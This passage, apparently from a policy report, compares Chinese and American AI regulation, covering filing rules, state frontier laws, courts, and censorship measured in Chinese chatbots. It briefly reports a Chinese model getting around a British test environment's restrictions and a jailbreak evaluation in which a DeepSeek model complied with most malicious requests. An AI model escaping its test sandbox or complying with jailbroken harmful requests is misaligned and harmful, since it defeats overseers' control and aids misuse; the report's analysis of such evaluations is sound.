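Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor at the University of Southern California, favours an explanation closer to the second. In "The Promise and Perils of China's Regulation of Artificial Intelligence" (2024), she argues that outsiders have paid too much attention to what Chinese AI rules forbid. In her view, the Interim Measures and similar local laws do very little to protect the public. They mainly signal to companies, investors and local officials that Beijing wants the industry to grow, and help coordinate their efforts. She thinks this deliberate leniency may give Chinese companies a short-term advantage over American and European ones, but risks leaving regulators unprepared when something goes badly wrong.

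If she is right, the strictness argument is much weaker, because Chinese developers would gain from their government's approach while American ones carried new burdens. The 2023 revision of the Interim Measures supports her, since the CAC dropped the demands that companies found hardest to meet. Her earlier work does too. Abiri (2025), in *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, cites a 2022 article in which she argued that Beijing used its crackdown on internet platforms to push large companies towards technologies such as AI and driverless cars. Abiri also finds that people in both China and the United States use the idea of an AI race to argue against regulation, which may give Beijing a motive for leniency.

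However, Zhang was mainly asking whether the rules protect the public, whereas the strictness argument depends on how much work they make for companies. A test of whether a chatbot refuses forbidden political questions, for example, does little to protect users, but developers still have to spend time and money on passing it. Zhang was also writing before the standard, with its detailed tests, and before the campaigns of 2025 and 2026. Those campaigns are evidence against the general claim that Beijing is lenient, but only weak evidence against the narrower claim that it is lenient towards its most valued developers, because the services that the CAC reported punishing seem to have been minor.

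The narrower claim is hard for outsiders to test. A CAC refusal to approve an important model from a leading company, or a six-month delay, would be good evidence against it, but both the company and the regulator would have reasons to keep such a case quiet.

### Which requirements can officials check?

CSET raises a different doubt in a note to its translation, saying it is unclear how enforceable the standard's stricter measures are, given the "cutthroat competition and rapid model iteration" among Chinese AI companies. These measures include new procedures for keeping personal information and copyrighted works out of training data unless the developer has permission. The brief note offers no cases, but the standard itself gives reasons to share the doubt.

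Officials can easily check how a chatbot behaves by asking it a few hundred questions and counting the refusals, and they can repeat the test after launch without the company's help. To check training data, they depend on samples and records from the company. A developer who trained on pirated books could leave them out of the records, and officials could seldom detect the omission from the finished model. Developers also gain from using as much data as they can find, so a company that was careful about its sources would fall behind its less careful competitors. The rules on output therefore probably constrain developers much more than the rules on data do.

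Reports from critics of the Chinese government are consistent with this. The advocacy group Human Rights in China says in its *Digital Rights Report July 2026* (2026) that political requirements are increasingly part of how Chinese AI systems are designed and operated. The group has no reason to exaggerate how well Chinese companies obey the law, although it may have reason to emphasize censorship.

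### Can the Party set its own rules aside?

Chinese officials may not remain bound by the rules they enforce today. The CAC is also the office of a Communist Party commission, and its website carries both names. It can rewrite its measures without a vote of the legislature, as it did with the 2023 draft. If Party leaders decided that a model was vital to national security, they could let it skip the wait for approval. A company or foreign government that objected to a secret exemption probably could not get a Chinese court to stop it. Americans who pass a law on the assumption that China will keep its rules would be relying on something China has not promised.

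This objection is strong against the slowed-rival version of the argument, which depends on Chinese rules continuing to hold developers back. It is weaker against the compatibility version, because a waiver next year can't change the fact that Chinese companies advanced under the rules officials enforced until then.

Regulators who can waive rules can also tighten them without warning. In November 2020, Chinese regulators halted the stock market listing of the payments company Ant Group two days before trading was due to start. Companies that remember this may well do more than the written rules require, because they can't be sure a court would protect them if they did only the minimum.

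The Party wouldn't need a waiver for the most sensitive uses, because internal and military models don't require filing. An exemption would matter mainly for a public chatbot, where the Party has the most reason to want the controls. It is unlikely to grant one, because its leaders worry about what millions of people read.

### How far companies comply

The registers are the best evidence that companies follow the rules. DeepSeek filed before it was famous. Huawei, Xiaomi, OPPO, vivo, Nubia, Samsung and Apple all filed the AI features that run on their phones, although Samsung and Apple, the two foreign companies, had strong commercial reasons to launch early if they thought they would not be penalized. For features like these, the standard requires the phone to check the AI's output against a keyword library and keep safety logs, which is unusual for a company like Apple to accept.

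Registrations also rose after the 2026 campaign began. Local regulators registered 68 apps in May and June, 133 in July and August, and 224 in September and October. Enforcement probably caused part of the rise, which came within a few months of officials and app stores starting to look for unregistered apps, but the number of AI products and users was growing anyway.

At the same time, the campaign showed that many smaller companies hadn't complied. At the end of June 2026, the two registers had a combined 1,586 entries. A few days later, the CAC reported that it had dealt with more than 14,000 offending products in about three months, almost nine times as many. The comparison is rough, because the 14,000 include individual agents and products with faults other than a missing filing. Still, the rules evidently reach smaller companies late and unevenly.

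The large developers matter most to the race objection, because a company selling a homework app built on someone else's model won't overtake OpenAI. These developers file their chatbots, test them and restrict what they say. Premise 2 of the strictness argument, that Chinese authorities enforce their rules, therefore holds fairly well for what the leading companies' public chatbots say. The evidence that authorities enforce the rules on those companies' training data is much weaker.

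## Stricter in what sense: Chinese and American rules compared

Chinese officials apply binding rules to public chatbots, but premise 1 of the strictness argument compares two countries, so its truth also depends on American law and on what "stricter" means. A country can be strict by making every chatbot wait for approval, or by letting chatbots launch freely but making their developers pay for the harm they cause.

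"Stricter" has at least six senses here: how many companies the rules cover, whether duties fall before or after release, what compliance costs, how much discretion officials have, how heavy the penalties are, and which harms the rules address. The timing of duties matters most to the race objection, because waiting for approval delays a developer. Advocates of the strictness argument tend to have timing in mind. Sheehan, for example, finds Chinese companies' pre-release vetting "far more burdensome" than anything in Trump's June 2026 order. That is true, but the order doesn't bind any developer, so a full comparison has to include state law and the courts.

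### American rules at the end of 2026

The United States has no general federal law on AI. *Techno-Federalism*, Jason Jia-Xi Wu's 2025 legal study of both countries, explains that federal agencies apply older laws within their own fields. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau oversees banks' AI models only where they affect consumer credit. The Federal Trade Commission can act against an AI company only if the company treats people unfairly or deceptively.

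The June order gave officials until 1 August to design its voluntary framework for testing frontier models. The draft had allowed 90 days for the tests, and the final version allows up to 30. Washington Examiner's *Trump signs AI order creating voluntary system for early government access* (2026) places this period before developers release a model "more broadly". Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers*, a law firm's summary, more exactly places it before developers give the model to "other trusted partners", who may receive it before the public does.

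Under President Trump's executive order on AI, the director of the National Security Agency decides which models are powerful enough to be covered, according to Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses*. The director bases the decision on a classified test of a model's hacking abilities. A clause quoted in Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* bars officials from reading this part of the order as authority to require licences, permits or clearance before release. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) notes that the order also gives no specifics on safety testing. The Commerce Department was already evaluating models before release under a separate voluntary programme.

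On 29 September, Trump and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed a White House accord on internal controls, outside auditors and board oversight, the Associated Press reported. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

The binding rules for frontier developers come from the states. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers companies that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, an amount only the largest training runs reach. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue have the heaviest duties. They must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and limit catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a model could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon.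 When these companies release a new frontier model, they must also publish a report that summarizes their risk assessments. State officials don't grade the report or approve the model.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, imposes similar duties but gives developers 72 hours to report a serious safety incident, compared with California's usual 15 days. Illinois also has a frontier-developer law, SB 315.

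Other state laws cover the companies that use AI. Colorado's 2024 act, the broadest of these, required businesses to assess AI systems used in fields such as hiring, housing and health care, and to explain decisions that went against a customer. In May 2026 the state replaced it with a law based on giving notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the new law dropped "many important safety and testing requirements", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026).

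### Law that was there before AI

A list of AI statutes leaves out much of American law. In *Testimony, Hearing on "AI Regulation and the Future of US Leadership"*, Thierer (2025) told a House subcommittee that existing law covers the harms AI can do. Thierer, a fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, was arguing for a moratorium on state AI rules. His examples included laws against deceptive business practices and discrimination, the power to recall dangerous products, and the right to sue over defective ones. He also cited a joint statement by the heads of four federal agencies, who said they would use their existing powers on automated systems, and similar guidance from the attorney general of Massachusetts.

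The June order likewise relies on older law. It directs the Attorney General to prioritize enforcing existing criminal statutes against people who use AI to break into computers (Rubin, Gass and colleagues, 2026, *President Trump Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Cybersecurity and Frontier Model Framework*).

Thierer wanted to show that new laws were unnecessary, but his point also counts against premise 1. A country can regulate AI heavily without a single statute that mentions it, so comparing the Interim Measures with the absence of a federal AI law overstates the difference. However, companies in China are subject to consumer, civil and criminal law as well as the CAC's rules, so the comparison should include general law in both countries.

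### Six comparisons

| Sense of "stricter" | China | United States | Which is stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | Almost anyone who offers an AI service to the mainland public | State frontier laws cover a few very large developers; general law covers everyone | China for public services, the United States for models kept in-house |
| Timing of duties | Mostly before release | Disclosure at release; incident reports and lawsuits afterwards | China |
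| Cost of compliance | Data screening, thousands of test questions, months of waiting | Published safety documents, legal advice on many states' laws, possible damages | China before release; unclear overall |
| Official discretion | Officials decide who passes, and courts rarely check them | Enforcers must persuade a court; federal testing is voluntary | China |
| Penalties | Mostly small fines, but officials can suspend a service | Small fines, but courts can award very large damages | China for closing services, the United States for damages |
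| Harms addressed | Mainly forbidden content, with some rules on minors, discrimination and deception | Catastrophic accidents and misuse, deception, discrimination, injury, copyright | Depends on the harm |

The cost row is the least certain because companies seldom disclose what they spend on compliance, though the required procedures give some idea. A Chinese start-up can't launch its chatbot until officials are satisfied with its training data and test results. An American start-up with the same product needs no such approval, and SB 53 doesn't apply to it unless it trains one of the world's largest models.

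Officials have more discretion in China partly because companies can't easily challenge them. Chinese law lets courts review administrative decisions, but Wu explains that the courts aren't independent of the Communist Party. Local governments control judges' pay and appointments, and they often intervene in lawsuits against themselves. A company that fails the CAC's test without learning why has little choice but to try again.

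American officials can also pressure a company without an AI law. In early 2026 the Pentagon quarrelled with Anthropic over safety limits the company wanted in its government contracts. In March, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to remove Anthropic from military work, Insurance Journal reports, although the National Security Agency kept working with it. But losing even a very large customer is a lesser threat than losing permission to operate.

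The fines for breaking AI rules are small in both countries. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53, and New York up to $3 million for a repeat offence. The maximum under China's amended Cybersecurity Law is about $1.4 million. Chinese officials can impose much larger fines for violations involving personal data. In 2022 the CAC fined the ride-hailing company Didi about 8 billion yuan, or $1.2 billion. For chatbots, Chinese officials' power to suspend the service is more important than their power to fine, whereas SB 53 gives California no power to take a model off the market.

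The two countries' rules focus on different harms. SB 53 concerns mass casualties and loss of control over a model, dangers that China addresses mainly in non-binding documents. The CAC's rules include duties that the First Amendment would almost certainly prevent American lawmakers from imposing, such as requiring chatbots to refuse questions that embarrass the government.

### One model in two countries

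Suppose a company with $2 billion in annual revenue trains a model above California's threshold and wants to launch the same chatbot in Shanghai and San Francisco. The case is hypothetical, because the leading American developers don't offer their chatbots in mainland China. In China, the company would have to:

- screen its training data and put the chatbot through the national standard's tests;
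- file the chatbot through Shanghai's internet regulator and wait for the CAC, probably for months;
- register users under their real names, and label the chatbot's output both visibly and in the metadata;
- stop forbidden content after launch, correct the model and report serious incidents, some of them at once.

In the United States, it would have to:

- publish its framework for catastrophic risk and follow it;
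- publish a report on the model no later than the day of release, with a summary of its risk assessments;
- report critical safety incidents to California within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger, and to New York within 72 hours once the RAISE Act is in force;
- send California regular summaries of the catastrophic risks from its own use of the model, normally every three months;
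- protect employees who report dangers.

It could also offer the model to the federal government for testing, but it wouldn't have to.

The Chinese procedure is stricter for this launch. In San Francisco, the company can open the chatbot to the public the same day it publishes its report. If the report reveals a worrying result, SB 53 does not itself block the launch, although the company's own framework might. In Shanghai, the company may have to delay the launch if the chatbot is too cautious about Chinese history, even if it is otherwise safe.

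The result changes if the company cancels both launches and keeps the model for its own engineers. In China, only the ethics measures and general law still apply, while in California the company must also follow its framework, report critical incidents and send the summaries on internal use. This case matters a good deal to a race over the most capable systems because American companies often hold back their best models.

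### Fifty states and one regulator

Critics of state regulation object that this comparison makes American rules look too light. They argue that an American company selling a chatbot nationwide has to check the laws of fifty states, which the industry calls a patchwork, while its Chinese competitor deals with one national regime. Thierer asked his audience to imagine an entrepreneur in a dorm room facing "hundreds of different regulatory definitions". If the critics are right, American companies may already carry the heavier burden, even though no single American rule is as demanding as China's filing requirement.

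The industry's best evidence is that some duties conflict. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports an example that Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), gave at a panel. Some laws require online services to check users' ages, while others restrict the personal information needed to do so. States may also define an AI product differently. Schruers said the costs fall most heavily on small businesses, and that some services could withdraw from states where compliance is too hard.

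The figures the industry quotes are less persuasive. The CCIA counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, but only 131 became law. It also estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. About $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue the group expects from faster AI adoption, a figure that rests on its own assumptions, as Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes. The estimate doesn't measure what companies spend on compliance, so it can't show that American rules cost them more than Chinese ones.

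For frontier developers, the state proposals are also more alike than the word "patchwork" suggests. A bill that failed in Utah in 2026 would have applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, put its heaviest duties on companies earning at least $500 million a year, and given them 15 days to report an incident, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). California's law, SB 53, uses the same three numbers, and the leading bill in Congress uses the same computing threshold. All three would exempt an entrepreneur working from a dorm room. A company that complied with SB 53 would have done much of the work needed to comply with Utah's bill.

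Some of this uniformity comes from industry. Wu describes how Workday, which makes software for personnel departments, wrote a model bill on AI in the workplace. Its wording appeared in bills in California, Illinois, Rhode Island, Connecticut, New York and Washington.

### How uniform is China?

Wu also questions the other half of the objection, that a Chinese company deals with one regulatory regime. He argues that local governments shape Chinese AI policy much more than outsiders assume. Beijing judges local officials by whether they meet its targets and pays less attention to how they do it. Officials therefore experiment, and the central government sometimes turns a successful experiment into a national rule, as it did with China's law on personal information.

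The results differ from city to city. Officials in Shenzhen want companies to bring AI products to market quickly, and the city's 2025 plan gives AI phones, computers and home appliances priority for subsidies. Wu thinks this approach gives companies more freedom but risks weaker oversight. Officials in Beijing give more weight to public services, social stability and security. Foreign cloud companies that rent space in Chinese data centres also face data storage and security rules that vary by locality.

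Chinese courts also differ from one another. In 2020 a Shenzhen court gave Tencent the copyright in an article that its writing software had produced. In 2023 the Beijing Internet Court ruled that the copyright in an image made with Stable Diffusion, a publicly available model, belonged to the user, not the developer. Wu considers the reasoning of the two decisions incompatible, and China's highest court hasn't settled the question. The conflict may be smaller than he suggests, since Tencent was both the developer and the user of its software. Wu also reports that local courts tend to favour local companies, which makes the law harder to predict for companies from other provinces.

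This only partly answers the patchwork objection. Most of Wu's examples concern subsidies, data centres and ownership, while the filing tests for a chatbot are the same in Shenzhen and Beijing. A company that completes its filing can offer the chatbot in every province. If a local experiment causes trouble, the Party's leadership can amend or suspend it. Wu thinks the centre has always had the authority to control local governments and lacked only the capacity.

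Washington has less authority over the states. Congress can override state laws only by passing a statute, and courts assume a statute doesn't override them unless Congress's intention is clear. By late November 2026 the main federal attempts to override state laws were an executive order, a framework and a proposed agency statement. The new Democratic majority may not want a single rulebook. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that Representative Lori Trahan is rewriting the leading House bill so that it would override only weaker state laws.

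An American company may therefore have more separate laws to read than a Chinese one, which makes compliance more complicated and can make it expensive for a small company. But even a hundred notice requirements would not give regulators the power to stop a launch. The objection is also mainly a reason to want one federal law instead of many state laws, and it gives little support to having no rules. Schruers himself told the panel that what matters is whether the country has "a harmonized national approach".

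### Where premise 1 holds

Premise 1 is true of public chatbots. China's rules cover more companies, apply earlier and give officials more discretion, and for most products they probably cost more to comply with before launch. An American law requiring safety tests before public release would bring American practice closer to what Chinese companies already do.

American rules are already stricter than China's on models that a company uses only in-house and on the mass-casualty risks that SB 53 covers. "China already does this" is therefore a poor reply to someone who opposes a new American law on either subject.

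The courts are the hardest part to fit into this comparison. In 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. The settlement was larger than the CAC's fine on Didi, and it didn't require a new statute or action by a regulator. In 2024, by contrast, the Guangzhou Internet Court ordered a Chinese company to pay 10,000 yuan, about $1,400, because its image generator had copied the Japanese character Ultraman.

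The gap between the American and Chinese payments is much smaller per work than in total. Anthropic's settlement works out at about $3,000 a book, roughly twice what the Guangzhou court awarded for one character. The total was so large because an American class action could combine the claims over nearly 500,000 books. A Chinese developer who trained on the same books would face less financial risk unless the rights holders could combine their claims in the same way.

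Large companies may have less to fear from Chinese courts in other ways too. Wu cites research by Angela Huyue Zhang on the Hangzhou Internet Court, in Alibaba's home city, which held Alibaba's shopping site Taobao liable in only about 1% of cases between 2019 and 2021. Those were shopping disputes, and many of the claims may have been weak, but with a rate that low, an AI company has little reason to expect a costly defeat.

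Damages can also cover harms that no written rule addresses. China's companion rules require a provider to step in when a user threatens suicide. In the United States, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a company that makes chatbot companions, after her 14-year-old son killed himself, and in 2025 a federal judge allowed the case to proceed. The Chinese company knows its duty before launch, whereas the American one has to guess what a jury might later decide and may delay or restrict a product out of caution. Outsiders seldom see such delays, so a comparison of written rules tends to understate how much American law restrains developers.

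Wu doubts that the threat of paying afterwards changes much. He says companies often treat fines as a cost of doing business, and he wants states to license AI developers and make them prove their systems safe before release. Anthropic's experience fits his view, since it kept releasing new models throughout the authors' lawsuit. A rich developer can pay for past conduct while it keeps working, but it can't pay to skip the wait for the CAC. China's rules on public chatbots are therefore stricter in terms of time, which is what the race objection is about, even if American courts cost developers more money.

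## Are the rules only about political speech?

Much of the work that delays a chatbot's launch in China is keeping the model off forbidden subjects. Americans who oppose new safety laws can therefore object that China practises censorship, not safety regulation, and that the strictness argument compares two different things.

Audrye Wong of the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, and her colleague Ryan Fedasiuk come close to this view. In *China's AI Governance Offensive Threatens U.S. Tech Leadership* (2026), they write that Beijing has so far viewed model safety "first and foremost through the lens of regime security". But they accept that China and the United States share some aims, such as stopping would-be bioterrorists and cybercriminals.

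Sheehan argues that the rules began as protection for the censorship system and have widened over the past two years to cover issues such as labels on AI-generated content, psychological harm to users and job losses. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, call control of politically sensitive content the core driver of China's binding AI rules and describe privacy, discrimination and labour as supplementary. Both sides agree on how the rules started but disagree about how significant the additions are, which the texts of the rules can partly settle.

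### What the 31 risks cover

The national standard sorts its 31 risks into five groups. The table shows the minimum number of test questions and banned keywords the standard requires for each group.

| Group in the standard | Risks | Examples | Minimum questions | Minimum keywords |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Violating "socialist core values" | 8 | Inciting subversion, separatism, terrorism, pornography | 400 | 1,600 |
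| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, gender, age, occupation, health | 450 | 900 |
| Commercial wrongs | 5 | Breach of copyright, leaked trade secrets, unfair competition | 100 | None |
| Rights of other people | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to health | 140 | None |
| Accuracy and reliability in specialized services | 2 | Grossly unscientific or useless answers | 40 | None |

The only political risks are in the first group, and they make up only part of it. Three of its eight risks clearly concern protecting the state: inciting subversion, endangering national security or the national image, and inciting separatism. Three more cover terrorism, ethnic hatred, and violence or pornography, which most Western chatbot companies also restrict. The last two, "false and harmful information" and anything else the law prohibits, are vague enough for officials to use against political criticism.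 By this count, three to five of the 31 risks are political, fewer than the nine that concern discrimination.

The count understates how much politics matters in practice. The standard leaves open the subject of 870 of the minimum 2,000 test questions, so the three risks that protect the state could account for between 150 and 1,020 (just over half) of them.

Evidence about enforcement suggests that officials focus more on political content. *Position* (Ball and Hackemann, 2026), a paper on how governments can misuse techniques for controlling AI models, cites a 2024 report that the CAC wanted companies to prepare 5,000 to 10,000 questions that a model must refuse, ten to twenty times the standard's minimum. About half reportedly concerned political ideology and criticism of the Communist Party. *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, by the political scientists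 Pan and Xu, quotes the CAC's account of its 2025 campaign against the misuse of AI. In it, the CAC praised two companies for getting better at blocking "politically sensitive and pornographic content".

None of the 31 risks is specifically about weapons, cyberattacks or a model escaping its operator's control. An assessor could include a question about nerve gas under national security, and a recipe would presumably count as a bad answer. But the standard sets a single pass mark across all 31 risks, so a model can give some bad answers and still pass. The test also checks how a model answers questions, without measuring what it could do for someone who had got past its refusals, as a test for dangerous capabilities does.

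In August 2026 Moonshot's Kimi K3 got around the restrictions of a test environment run by Britain's AI Security Institute, according to The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). A Chinese company could ask a model every question the standard requires without learning that the model could get around such restrictions.

### Labels, companions and jobs

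The labelling measures and the rules on AI companions are the best evidence that Chinese regulation has widened beyond political speech. A company has to label an AI-generated picture of a cat as well as a fake photograph of a protest. The labelling duty is meant to prevent deception, although the code hidden in the file could also help officials trace a rumour to the service that produced it.

China's rules on companion chatbots are further from censorship, since they deal with emotional dependence and suicide, harms over which American parents have sued chatbot companies. If an American legislator proposed a law on companion chatbots and opponents objected that it would slow the United States in its AI race with China, "China already does this" would be a fair reply.

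There is less evidence that the rules address job losses. Sheehan lists job losses among the government's newer concerns but doesn't name a rule that requires AI developers to address them. The earlier protection for delivery drivers, in the rule on recommendation algorithms, applied to people who still had their jobs. The AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding document from 2025, contains the fullest official statement on job losses and predicts a "significant decline in demand for traditional labor".

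China's binding rules cover more than political speech. Most of the provisions that go beyond it concern harm to individual users, while the leading American safety proposals mainly address mass casualties and loss of control of AI.

### Does any binding duty cover dangerous capabilities?

Chinese regulators wrote about dangerous capabilities in a filing document as early as February 2024. In *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2024), the forerunner of the national standard, the standards committee TC260 told providers to be cautious about AI that might deceive people, copy itself or modify itself. It also told them to focus on the risk of people using generative AI to write malware or make biological or chemical weapons.

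This instruction had little practical force because it was in chapter 4, and the safety assessment that companies had to submit covered only chapters 5 to 8. A company could pass without showing that it had considered biological weapons. When the committee turned its document into the 2025 national standard, it kept the question banks and keyword lists but dropped chapter 4, which contained the only passage on catastrophic risk. The new standard's requirements for data, models and services don't repeat the instruction.

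The 2026 ethics measures come closer, because they require expert review of highly autonomous decision-making systems for safety-sensitive settings. That requirement could cover an AI that controls a power station, but it is less likely to cover a general-purpose model that happens to be good at hacking.

The CAC also issued joint guidelines on AI agents in May 2026. Under the guidelines, developers should improve their ability to detect, block and recover from an agent's improper behaviour, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines name "operational loss of control" as a security risk. This is the closest Chinese regulators have come to telling developers what to do about a system that stops following instructions. But The Straits Times mentions no test, filing duty or penalty for the guidelines, which suggests they have much less force than the Interim Measures.

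China's export law did gain a binding duty tied to dangerous capabilities in October 2026. The Ministry of Commerce and the Ministry of Science and Technology proposed adding 40 technologies to the export control list, 23 of them in AI. The draft would ban the export of AI tools able to attack critical infrastructure, government networks or military targets, and would require licences to export the core technology of the largest and best models. The draft isn't law yet, but ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026) reports that exporters have had to register all 40 technologies since 16 October, so a Chinese company must now tell the government before selling or licensing such a hacking tool abroad.

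The ministry's spokesperson said the planned export curbs were meant to prevent misuse and "ensure that AI remains under human control", according to The Straits Times' *China plans AI export curbs to exert control over key tech* (2026). In ChinaTalk's view, the controls on frontier models mainly protect Chinese intellectual property, and those on cyber capabilities mainly protect the state. One threshold for a frontier model is 10^26 computing operations, the same as in California's SB 53. No released Chinese model is thought to have reached it, and the largest have used about a fifth as much. Four Chinese models, including Kimi K3, already meet a second threshold of two trillion parameters.

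Whatever the motive, the duty to register applies to exports. Under the draft, a laboratory in Beijing could train a model that can break into a power grid and use it on its own computers without registering anything.

The draft may already have changed how companies behave. Ding and Anderson reported in November, in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban*, that recent models from Alibaba, Tencent and Moonshot had weaker offensive abilities and better defensive ones. Tencent cut back the cyber functions of its Hy4 model before release, and Alibaba kept the weights of its newest Qwen model private. But the draft was only weeks old, and the companies had other reasons to act. Hackers had used a DeepSeek model against organizations in 14 countries, and American companies had been restricting their most capable models for months. Z.AI had done security reviews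 of its GLM-5.3 model in August, well before the draft.

### The AI Safety Governance Framework

The fullest Chinese discussion of catastrophic risk is in the AI Safety Governance Framework. TC260 and China's national computer emergency centre, both of which answer to the CAC, published the first version in September 2024 and a revised one a year later. Companies including Alibaba and Huawei contributed.

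The drafters of the first version wrote that they couldn't rule out a future AI that acquired resources on its own, copied itself, became self-aware and competed with humans for control. The revised version adds the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence and recommends "circuit breakers and one-click control" for extreme situations. It also warns that terrorists could use AI to learn about nuclear, biological and chemical weapons, and advises developers to keep sensitive material on these subjects out of their training data. These passages are much closer to American safety proposals than anything in the 31 risks.

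The framework isn't binding. Sheehan and Singer compare it to the voluntary risk management framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), but they expect China to turn its version into binding rules faster. TC260 published a draft plan for the necessary standards four months after the framework's first version, and began recruiting organizations to write a standard on grading AI risks ten days after the second.

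Sheehan and Singer considered whether the framework was diplomacy, written to make China look responsible abroad, and concluded that its main audience is domestic because it had already led to Chinese standards. The CAC also released the second version during its own cybersecurity week rather than at the United Nations meetings a week later. Some evidence does point to diplomacy, since both versions came with an official English translation and the drafters cite a Chinese initiative on global AI governance as a reason for the first.

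Chinese leaders have since repeated the message. In July 2026 President Xi Jinping said that AI should "always remain under human control". But two years after the framework's first version, the parts that regulators have made binding are mostly about labels. China's top economic planning agency said in early November that it was speeding up safety standards for developers, and officials could still turn the warnings about weapons into rules. Until they do, the framework shows what Chinese officials worry about but little of what Chinese companies must do.

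Companies have made voluntary commitments too. Zhipu AI, now called Z.AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Signatories promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its severe risks below limits they had set themselves. That December, 17 Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, signed domestic commitments drawn up by an industry alliance. Neither set is legally enforceable. These commitments put the Chinese signatories in roughly the position American developers were in before SB 53.

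### How much Chinese models censor

If the rules mostly concern political speech, they should have affected how Chinese models answer political questions. Pan and Xu tested this by asking four Chinese models and five foreign ones 145 questions about Chinese politics. They drew the questions from events censored on social media, reports by the advocacy group Human Rights Watch, and Wikipedia pages that China had blocked. They asked each model every question 100 times, in separate conversations.

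| Model, asked in Chinese | Questions refused |
|---|---|
| BaiChuan (China, 2023) | 60% |
| DeepSeek (China, 2025) | About 36% |
| Ernie Bot (China, 2023) | 32% |
| ChatGLM (China, 2023) | 10% |
| Five American models (2023 and 2025) | 0 to 2.8% |

Some of the answers were also false. One Chinese model described Liu Xiaobo, the imprisoned Nobel Peace Prize winner, as a Japanese scientist known for his work on nuclear weapons technology. About 22% of DeepSeek's answers were completely inaccurate, compared with 6% to 10% for the American models. BaiChuan and ChatGLM, at about 8%, were within the American range, so the refusals are stronger evidence of censorship than the false answers.

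Pan and Xu also considered other explanations. If Chinese models refused because they were technically weaker, they should have refused harmless questions as often as sensitive ones, but the difference between Chinese and foreign models was much smaller on 30 less sensitive topics. Chinese training data, which censors have already cleaned, could also explain the refusals. But the Chinese models refused far more often than the foreign ones in English too, and the language made less difference than whether the model was Chinese or foreign.

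ChatGLM, the Chinese model that refused least, was released before the Interim Measures took effect. The timing fits the theory that the rules caused the refusals, but this is only one model, and its developer may have made different choices. Pan and Xu caution that their study is observational and doesn't establish cause.

CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre and a part of NIST, reached a similar result by another method. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, published in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The DeepSeek models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Communist Party narratives as the American ones. The rate was still fairly low. DeepSeek V3.1 went along with such claims in 5% of its English answers and 12% of its Chinese ones, according to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek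 AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*.

CAISI later tested Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking with a larger set of questions, so the scores aren't comparable with the earlier ones. The model agreed with about 26% of the Party's talking points in Chinese, 7% in English, and very few in Spanish and Arabic (NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of Kimi K2 Thinking*). Moonshot may have concentrated on the language that officials and Chinese users would use to question the model.

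Chinese rules don't explain all of the slant. *Model Audit*, an online study, asked nine models, seven of them American, 828 politically sensitive questions. Every model's answers were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions in Chinese than in English. American companies don't have to satisfy the CAC, so the most likely cause is the Chinese text that all the models were trained on.

The DeepSeek evaluation's most useful result for the strictness argument concerns malicious use rather than politics. CAISI gave the models openly malicious requests together with a common jailbreak, a trick for getting past a model's refusals. R1-0528, the most resistant DeepSeek model, complied with 94% of the requests, compared with 8% for the American models. In its later report, CAISI called R1-0528 the most censored Chinese model it had tested. DeepSeek had evidently put much more work into controlling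 what the model said about Taiwan than into preventing criminals from misusing it.

An independent repeat of the evaluation would be valuable, because CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, whose secretary, Howard Lutnick, used the evaluation to announce that American AI "dominates". The evaluation also doesn't show how often the same jailbreak would have overcome the political refusals. Still, a gap of 94% to 8% would be hard to explain if China's approval procedure were screening models for misuse.

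### What a content rule can show

The objection is right about the purpose of the main rules, but developers can still have to spend time and money complying with a rule that has a bad purpose. Ball and Hackemann describe how companies control what a model says by filtering the training data, training the finished model to prefer some answers to others, and adding instructions or filters that work while people use it. Western companies use the same methods to stop a chatbot from explaining how to build a bomb. Removing material about separatism from training data is therefore much the same kind of work as removing material about nerve agents.

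The work also affects the model itself. Wong and Fedasiuk note that DeepSeek's models keep their political slant even when researchers download them and remove the basic filters. This supports premise 3, that the rules burden model development as well as restricting what models may output. How much that burden limited the models' abilities is a separate question.

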